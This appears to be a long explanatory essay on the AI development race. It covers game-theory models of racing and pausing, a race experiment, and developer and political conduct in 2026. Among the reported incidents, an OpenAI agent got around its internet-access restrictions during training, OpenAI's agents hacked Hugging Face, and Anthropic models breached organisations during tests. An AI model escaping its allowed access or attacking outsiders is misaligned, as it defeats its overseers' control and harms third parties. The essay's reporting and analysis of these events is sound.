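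The pair predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction now looks shakier. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against a donor's interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but it comes closer than the pair would have expected.

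Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary with its definition. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that would outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people gave a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system, and others expected a weaker version in 2028.

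The panel's dates don't fit well with company leaders' claims that AGI is only a year or two away. They are also a weak basis for reassurance, because the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The critics can fairly say that nobody has shown AGI to be close, but they can't fairly call belief in imminent AGI a misconception.

### If the milestone doesn't matter

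Narayanan and Kapoor's most important claim for anyone hoping to slow the race is that reaching AGI first would give a country very little advantage. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so secrets get out. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and they did not expect either country to gain a lasting lead. They think a country's advantage will come from how well it uses AI.

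This conclusion depends on AI research keeping to its usual pace. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months might be decisive. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. He doubts that self-improvement alone would cause one, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. An AI might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but finding out whether it worked would still take years of clinical trials. A LessWrong essay, *AI is not normal technology*, replies that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first, and that a slow start doesn't make it like earlier technologies.

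A leader who accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would have less reason to gamble on getting to AGI first, but she might not want developers to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor say society needn't worry so much about how fast AI's abilities grow, because benefits and harms come when people deploy it. They also think drastic measures to prevent superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

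Others have drawn more competitive lessons from the same idea. Asia Times warned that America might win on speculative breakthroughs and still fall behind China in using AI across its economy. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) cites two analysts who want the United States to concentrate on practical applications to win the AI race. A government that took this advice would stop chasing AGI, but it might press companies to get AI into offices and factories even sooner.

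## The view that well-informed rivals would race anyway

A company leader could agree that AGI is a vague goal, or that nobody will control superintelligence, and still hurry because she can't make her competitors slow down. If she delays a model to test it and they don't delay theirs, she loses customers and the world gets a risky system anyway. On this view, developers race because of their incentives, and teaching people about AI won't slow them down.

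Game theorists describe two situations this leader might be in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, each side does best by holding back, provided it trusts the other to hold back too. Developers' beliefs about AI can determine which game they are in.

### Two developers and one prize

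The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Two developers each choose to be fast or careful. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, unless people lose control of the AI, in which case both get −100. The probability of losing control is 40% if both developers are fast, 30% if one is, and 5% if neither is. A fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win.

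Suppose both are fast. They have a 60% chance of keeping control, in which case each can expect 50, and a 40% chance of getting −100. On average each gets 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| What both developers believe | Both fast | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true risks | −10 | 33 | −23 | 42.5 |
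| Risks a tenth as large | 44 | 84.3 | 6.7 | 49.25 |
| The true risks, but a rival's win counts as −100 | −40 | 26 | −86 | −5 |

Developers who know the true risks are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching its rival. If the rival is careful, a developer gets 42.5 by being careful and 33 by being fast. If the rival is fast, it gets −23 by being careful and −10 by being fast. A developer should therefore be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to be careful too.

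If both rivals think the risks are a tenth of their actual size, they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Being fast looks better to each whether or not the other is fast, so both are fast. Each expects a payoff of 44, but they will average −10. The misconception causes this race, and even underestimating the risks by a fifth is enough to make the assurance game look like a prisoner's dilemma.

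Developers who fully understand the risks but dread a rival's win also face a dilemma. They race to an outcome that each rates at −40, although one rated at −5 was available. Warning them about losing control would achieve nothing, since they already know about it. With these numbers, the dilemma arises even if each considers a rival's win only a quarter as bad as losing control.

Developers would stop racing if the technology were dangerous enough. If all the risks were one and a half times as large, and a rival's win counted as 0 again, being careful would be better even against a fast rival. That is close to the situation Yudkowsky and Soares believe developers are in.

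Correct beliefs about risk can make restraint possible, but they don't guarantee it. Both developers need to hold these beliefs, and it must be common knowledge that they do. If one developer still thinks the risks are a tenth of their actual size, it will move fast, and a well-informed rival that knows this will move fast too.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, which later work builds on, of an AI race in which every team understands the danger. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team can therefore raise its score by up to one point by giving up all its precautions,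 but if it then wins, disaster is certain.

One might expect teams to behave better if they know more about how the race is going. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge often makes disaster more likely. Take two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, with capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

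- 0% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if each team knows both

A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rival has an even chance of winning, and cutting corners on safety would improve that chance too little to justify the danger. A team that knows it is weaker has more reason to take that risk. When both teams know they are nearly level, a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race, so both keep cutting safety further.

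The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and how hostile they are to each other. With full information, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%. If the two teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, it falls from 42% to 23%.

The information in the model is about rivals' abilities, not the danger, so these results don't show that warnings about AI backfire. They do suggest that public tests ranking AI models have a drawback, because they let every developer see how close its competitors are.

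That cost may be smaller than the model implies. The team with the highest score always wins in it, whereas luck plays a part in real research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. In their version, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m grows, even the smallest lead becomes certain to win.

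In the plotted case, letting each state see the other's capability makes disaster more likely only when m is above 6. In less decisive races it makes disaster less likely, because the states often discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but no developer can choose to be ignorant of its own work.

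Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states are more likely to consider a race decisive when they expect quick progress and feel certain about how to achieve it. If so, confident predictions of imminent AGI could lead developers to cut corners even if everyone judged the danger correctly. In 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

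States have also raced because they were wrong about a rival. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had four and that it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American build-up on the mistaken estimate. The estimate may have started the build-up, but the United States continued it after discovering the error, and had built over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

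### Racing at an expected loss

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when the danger would be great enough to make restraint possible. In their model, published by RAND, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

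(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and x is 0.1, the gain is 40. If the countries think the expected harm from acceleration is below 40, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they think it is higher, they can both do best by holding back, as in an assurance game. A better understanding of the danger could move them from the dilemma to the assurance game.

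Yet each country still accelerates if it expects the other to, however large c is. A country that holds back alone still suffers the full harm of a catastrophe and is more likely to lose the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state pauses alone if the catastrophe would be terrible enough. The models differ because Abraham and colleagues assume that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which they acknowledge might be wrong. If one country's caution makes catastrophe less likely, that country has a reason to be careful whatever its rival does.

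*The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that a race stops only if each developer must itself bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much private liability this would take. A disaster that hits everyone equally may give no single developer a reason to wait. Liability for causing the disaster would provide that reason, as long as the developer would survive to pay.

Companies may race even when they expect to regret it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the made-up example, the two developers who know the true risks can also end up racing at an expected loss. Each expects −10 when both are fast, but would expect −23 if it became careful while its rival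 stayed fast.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Mergers could therefore reduce the danger, although they would also concentrate power over AI in fewer firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A limit on computing power would delay AGI in this model, but in some markets it would also make AGI more dangerous.

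### Whether rivals can learn to wait

Real developers choose their pace repeatedly, which gives them a chance to reward restraint and punish cheating. In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round. The two countries can agree to keep to the baseline unless one of them accelerates, in which case both will accelerate from then on.

The threat of a permanent race deters cheating best when AGI is far away, because each country expects many more rounds and can lose more from such a race than it could gain by cheating once. If AGI might arrive in the next round, a country that cheats may win before others can punish it. People who convince developers that AGI is imminent could therefore make restraint harder to sustain, even if they are right.

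When AGI is distant, countries can also sustain the agreement if mutual restraint benefits them more in each round than mutual acceleration. That might be true of companies, which would save on chips and electricity if they all slowed down. But a company that sped up alone could earn a great deal before the others noticed, since customers quickly move to newer models. Each side would need a way to check what the other was doing.

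*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines how the timing of a pause affects its chances. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and face a risk of disaster once the more capable system gets ahead of safety research. If the firms are equally advanced and only a little past the safe point, they can both find it worthwhile to pause and let safety research catch up. If they are further past it, they race, probably because a longer wait for safety research would cost them more profit.

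Faster safety research and greater danger both make a joint pause easier in this model, and patient firms are more willing to wait. But even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can, the firms may still race if each expects the other to. Funding safety research helps them stop, but it doesn't give either firm a reason to trust the other.

Most of these models assume that rivals choose at the same moment, so neither can influence the other. In reality, each can watch what the other does, and restraint might spread that way. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too, and that racing is therefore against its own interest. In the made-up example, a developer that becomes careful gets −23 if its rival stays fast, but 42.5 if its rival follows. The argument for slowing down first is much stronger if the rival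 is watching and would also prefer to slow down.

### An experiment with informed players

Mathematical models assume that rivals calculate their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han report how real people behaved in an experimental race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who had played in 172 pairs.

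Each player represented a company. In every round, each of the two players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid slightly more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always chose Unsafe, and proportionally lower for those who chose it less often. Players could see their current risk on the screen, so they knew how dangerous their choices were.

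The players had a strong reason to take the risk. Over nine rounds, the average game length under the rules, two players in the 90% group who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would average about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against someone who always chose Safe, would win the race and average about 99.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would take fewer chances at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. They also could not predict a player's choices from how much risk the player had accepted in an earlier gamble. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group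 after seeing how the first two behaved.

The rival's last move was a better guide to a player's next choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the ratio was about 1.9. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

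The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and no longer so when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those ahead were somewhat more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

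The experiment shows that many people will knowingly take a risk when a rival might otherwise beat them, but it can't show how they would respond to a shared catastrophe, because a setback harmed only the winner. Unlike the participants, chief executives have far more than a few pounds at stake and can talk to their rivals.

In theory, falling behind can make a competitor more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that lags behind a moderately hostile rival won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, a large gap is more dangerous. OpenAI seems to have reacted to falling behind by speeding up. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important tests, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and moved resources away from other planned products to compete. That doesn't establish that OpenAI cut back on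 safety.

### What developers did in 2026

The people who run frontier developers are among the best informed about AI, so their conduct is a useful test of whether well-informed rivals would race anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on when it would stop developing more dangerous models. It had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the new version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rival laboratories carried on.

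Anthropic had warned about AI's dangers for years, so it is hard to blame the change on ignorance. The change also resembles the leading team's behavior in Racing to the Precipice when all teams know each other's capabilities. That team takes every precaution if it is far enough ahead, and fewer as its closest rival catches up. But a company that simply wanted to sell more models could give the same explanation.

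Developers have since asked for ways to slow down together. The employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for government help to do so. In September, Dario Amodei called for three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside each developer, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

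The pledge shows that one developer will follow another, but having evaluators on site doesn't have to delay a model at all. Neither company promised to slow down on its own, which the second step would require of the whole industry. The third step depends on governments, and the United States and China were only beginning to arrange talks.

Developers would act this way in an assurance game, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games they would rather all slow down than all race. Once they agree to slow down, developers in an assurance game need only a way to check that everyone is keeping the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would break the agreement if it could do so unpunished, so they would need a law or some other penalty.

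Companies that wanted to slow down together would need nearly everyone to take part. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If Meta keeps going at full speed, companies that would otherwise gladly join a slowdown have a reason not to.

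Nevertheless, some developers slowed down alone. During its August pause, OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

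These pauses disprove the strongest version of the view, that competition leaves developers no room to slow down. Both companies paused without waiting for their rivals to stop. OpenAI survived the interruptions, and by the end of September it was seeking new investment at a much higher valuation.

If a developer stops after its AI attacks outsiders, that is weaker evidence that it would slow down to protect everyone else. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. A developer in that position can expect lawsuits and official investigations, and may struggle to sell its products, so it has a selfish reason to stop. This fits the argument in *The Suicide Region* that developers respond to consequences they bear themselves. They might not respond the same way to a gradual increase in the risk of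 human extinction.

The pauses were also limited. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its large training run, and Anthropic kept releasing new models in September. Anthropic's releases show that one developer's pause didn't stop the others. They don't show that Anthropic sped up to exploit OpenAI's difficulties, since most of the work on those models must have been finished earlier.

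On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Nobody can enforce it in court, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Auditors could still help if they told developers which rivals were neglecting safety, because a developer in an assurance game needs to know whether the others are being careful.

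### What better information could still do

Knowing about a risk doesn't ensure that people inside a company act on it. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 people at IBM who build AI agents. The interviewees put risks to the product and the business ahead of wider harms such as job losses, and hesitated to adopt safeguards that conflicted with their schedules. IBM isn't a frontier developer, so this is weak evidence about the companies leading the race. But it suggests that training staff to recognise a danger may achieve little if their employer rewards them for shipping on time.

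If incentives determine how fast developers move, the public can slow them down by penalizing haste. Governments could, for example, fine a developer that skips tests or make it pay for the harm its models cause. How large the penalty must be depends on what developers believe. In the made-up example, developers who know the true risks would choose to be careful whatever their rival did if the penalty for being fast were above 13. The penalty would have to exceed 37.3 if they thought the risks were a tenth as large, and 46 if they knew the risks but counted a rival's win as −100.

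A law could therefore slow developers down without changing their minds, but a smaller penalty would be enough if they understood the danger. Lawmakers are unlikely to set a penalty unless they or their voters think the danger is real.

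## The view that speed is right and fear is the error

Penalizing haste makes sense only if haste is dangerous. Some officials, investors and executives think it isn't, or that delay is more dangerous. They agree that the public misunderstands AI, but they think people are too afraid of it. In their view, this fear leads to rules that slow the development of a technology that would make people healthier and richer.

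Marc Andreessen has argued for this view at length. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that paid for the website against SB 1047, and now sits on President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called developing AI "a moral obligation" and described public fear of it as a moral panic. He acknowledged that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, but said hysteria makes serious problems harder to confront.

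Trump expressed a similar view in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, and that AI was "going to be more good than bad, but by a lot" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). The next day he called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He acknowledged that some regulation was needed but did not say what it should be.

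Mark Zuckerberg's position is milder. In a post of 15 September, quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he said that each company should slow down when safety requires it, without waiting for an industry-wide agreement. He also urged companies to put most of their computing power into products instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Amodei has a similar concern, so the two men disagree more about coordination than about caution.

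Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its stated main goal is to elect people from both parties who support a single federal policy on AI instead of separate state policies. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said its candidates would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework". The group doesn't say it opposes all rules, though its backers want lighter ones.

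### Delay costs lives and income

In an October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", according to Fortune (2023). If AI will one day save a million lives a year, a pause that delays that day by six months will lead to 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. Nobody will know who these people were, so a politician who causes the delay will probably escape blame, whereas one who permits a disaster won't. This is the best reason to think that the public and its representatives give too little weight to the harm done by delay.

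The million is only an illustration, and Andreessen's sentence contains no number. In his 2023 essay, he argues that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and that AI will add to that intelligence. He expects new medicines and faster growth in productivity and wages. In notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected that the same intelligence also produced weapons. Even if Andreessen is right about the total benefit, we can't work out from it how much would be lost in a six-month delay.

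A six-month pause in training might delay new cures by much less than six months. Andreessen himself thinks many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026, *Beyond P(doom)*). If hospitals are slow to use the AI they can already buy, a better model will save few extra lives until that changes. This is a good reason to make AI easier to adopt, but a weaker reason to train the next model sooner.

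The day after reporting on the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The question has less force now that scientists use general-purpose models in their research. A pause in training those models would probably slow some of that work, even if unintentionally.

Opponents of a pause also have to compare the harm it would do with the danger it might avert. About eight billion people are alive today, so a pause that led to 500,000 deaths would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 16,000. The argument from delay therefore works only if a pause would do almost nothing to reduce that danger, or would increase it. Andreessen thinks there is no such danger. Others expect a pause to let China take the lead.

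### A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of speed

In his essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk". He believes the Chinese government sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and means to export that approach along with its telecoms networks and consumer apps. He argues that the West should therefore develop AI as fast as it can. Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

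Whether China is racing at all is a separate dispute. Suppose it is, and that racing makes an American win more likely but also makes people more likely to lose control of AI. Roughly speaking, racing is worthwhile if

g × D > r × C

where g is the increase in the chance of an American win, D is how much worse a Chinese win would be, r is the increase in the chance of losing control, and C is how bad losing control would be. If racing adds 30 percentage points to the first chance and 10 to the second, it makes sense only for someone who thinks a Chinese win would be at least a third as bad as losing control.

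The China argument can therefore hold if there is some doubt about control, but not if there is much doubt and losing control is also believed to mean extinction. Trump and Andreessen avoid the trade-off by treating r as zero. Andreessen argues that AI is code, which people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But software can do what its makers have forbidden without being alive, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

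Andreessen's fear of Chinese exports is easier to defend, because it concerns AI that companies can already sell. An authoritarian government could use ordinary face recognition or censorship software even if no one builds superintelligence. But American companies would compete with those exports better by selling cheap, useful products than by finishing the next frontier model a few months early.

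Amodei also worries about giving China an advantage, and wants any agreement with it to be verifiable. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) acknowledges this but warns that an international body would let foreign governments restrict what American AI may output. This objection is to one way of slowing down, and would apply even if the danger were real.

### Rules written in alarm protect the biggest companies

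Andreessen thinks AI regulation has the same two kinds of supporter as alcohol prohibition does in a story economists tell about Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported prohibition because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers supported it because it let them sell drink without legal competitors. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. He says those banks are now much larger, but they might have grown without the law.

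David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, applies this to Amodei. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compared the federal oversight that Amodei favours to a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. Developers would have to queue to have every new model tested. A company with billions in the bank can afford to wait, but a start-up may run out of money.

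Anthropic would have something to gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf thinks the current race for customers and investment is a recipe for the worst outcomes and that its leaders shouldn't be the ones to police it, but he doesn't conclude that AI should go unregulated.

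Trump made a different argument against the same executives, asking when business leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. If the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, Sacks is wrong to say it wants them in order to entrench itself. Sacks at least has a precedent, since American railroads used federal regulation to guarantee their profits in the 19th century, according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026).

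Opponents of the rules have interests too. Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) present themselves as defenders of start-ups against bad government policy, yet Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, as Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) notes. Jensen Huang told a conference "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers need to do so.

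Since both sides stand to profit, looking at the rules themselves is more useful. The worry about incumbents is strongest when companies ask for permission to coordinate, because a cartel would ask for the same thing. Amodei wanted waivers from antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, so that developers could agree on a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the public should be deeply suspicious of AI companies that seek such exemptions while calling for new rules, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*.

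The worry that rules entrench the biggest companies is weaker when a rule exempts small ones. A revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 can limit the most expensive duties to the largest developers. Even if rules did entrench the biggest companies, AI might be safer as a result, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests.

### Earlier scares proved exaggerated

Andreessen says every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about technologies such as typewriters, radio and cars. Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die* calls all the warnings amusing in hindsight.

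AI has had false alarms too. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The Blaze observes that the model now looks primitive, and concludes that we should demand more evidence for the next warning. That's reasonable, but a warning that was wrong about one model can still be right about later ones. AI that out-persuades champion debaters would clearly be useful to propagandists.

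The archive isn't a fair sample of past warnings. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, why those people aren't in the archive. Alice Hamilton, an American physician, correctly warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison people. Anyone estimating how often such warnings come true would have to count hers as well as the mistaken ones about typewriters. Some warnings also look foolish later because people took precautions in response.

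A further problem is that every past warning of extinction must have been false, since nobody would be here to check if one had come true. The record would look the same whether such warnings were absurd or we had been lucky.

Some of the scares that Andreessen counts as false may have been partly true. He dismisses the fear that outsourcing would destroy jobs in the 2000s by pointing out that by 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever. But as the NonZero Newsletter replies, Americans feared that jobs would move from the United States to China, and we can't tell from a worldwide total whether that happened.

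Andreessen also complains that people who predict catastrophe never say what would prove them wrong. Amodei has come closer to doing so. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). If agents in September 2027 still can't do anything like that in tests, people should trust his forecasts less.

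### The hacks of summer 2026

Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, but supporters of speed can see the same events as a system correcting itself. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, paused training and added safeguards without a new law requiring it to. Sacks told developers who were frightened by their own models to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He added that a company whose product enables a serious cyberattack faces "massive product-liability exposure".

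Zuckerberg thinks customers also give developers a reason to be careful. According to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, he wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He noted that Meta didn't ask its rivals to wait when it delayed its Muse agent. Trump says the government already has enough power over the companies and has used it to stop Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

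But those incentives existed before July, and the attack happened anyway. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's agents, so it couldn't protect itself by choosing a better-behaved product. An agent that does exactly what its user asks may still harm other people, particularly if the user is a criminal. Liability gives outsiders some protection, but only after the harm and only up to what the company can pay. Investors don't seem to have punished OpenAI much either.

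People who expect to lose control of AI also have to explain why OpenAI could still stop its agents. They usually answer that these agents weren't capable enough to resist.

Later incidents should help show which of the two readings is right. If developers learn from their failures, more capable agents should break out less often and do less damage. The first evidence was mixed, since the agent got around its restrictions on 20 September only weeks after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, but the company quickly stopped that training run.

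### What people should hear

If fear of AI is mistaken, communication should reassure people, show them what AI can do for them and correct exaggerated reports. Andreessen opened his 2023 essay by announcing "good news". Leading the Future describes its programme as "positive" and "forward-looking", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Some alarm about AI has been excessive. Amodei now wants to slow AI down, but he concedes that the models of 2023, when many people first called for a pause, could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. By his account, anyone who feared such attacks from that year's chatbots was overestimating them.

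It is much harder to show that people overrate the danger today. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so their beliefs can't be compared with a known fact. When Sacks said in 2025 that there was "simply no evidence" for the level of concern about superintelligence and job losses, he was judging disputed forecasts.

Reassurance can be exaggerated too. In 2026 Andreessen called stories about AI taking jobs "all fake". Weeks later, Meta cut 8,000 jobs and Intuit cut about 17% of its workforce, during a wave of layoffs that technology companies attributed at least partly to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and new jobs may replace the old ones, as Andreessen expects. But workers who have just lost their jobs to AI are unlikely to believe further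 reassurance.

Some campaigns for speed appeal to fear. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, set out to advertise the industry's legislative agenda, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Wired later found that the group was paying influencers $5,000 a video to read scripted messages about Chinese AI, as doc.surf's *Leading the Future* recounts. A viewer who believed these messages might support faster AI development in America out of fear of China.

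## What the public believes about AI and its pace

Polls show that very few Americans want AI to move faster, so advertising about China has not persuaded most of them that it should. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. Poll results vary much more on how dangerous Americans think AI is and what they would give up to slow it down.

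### The polls of autumn 2026

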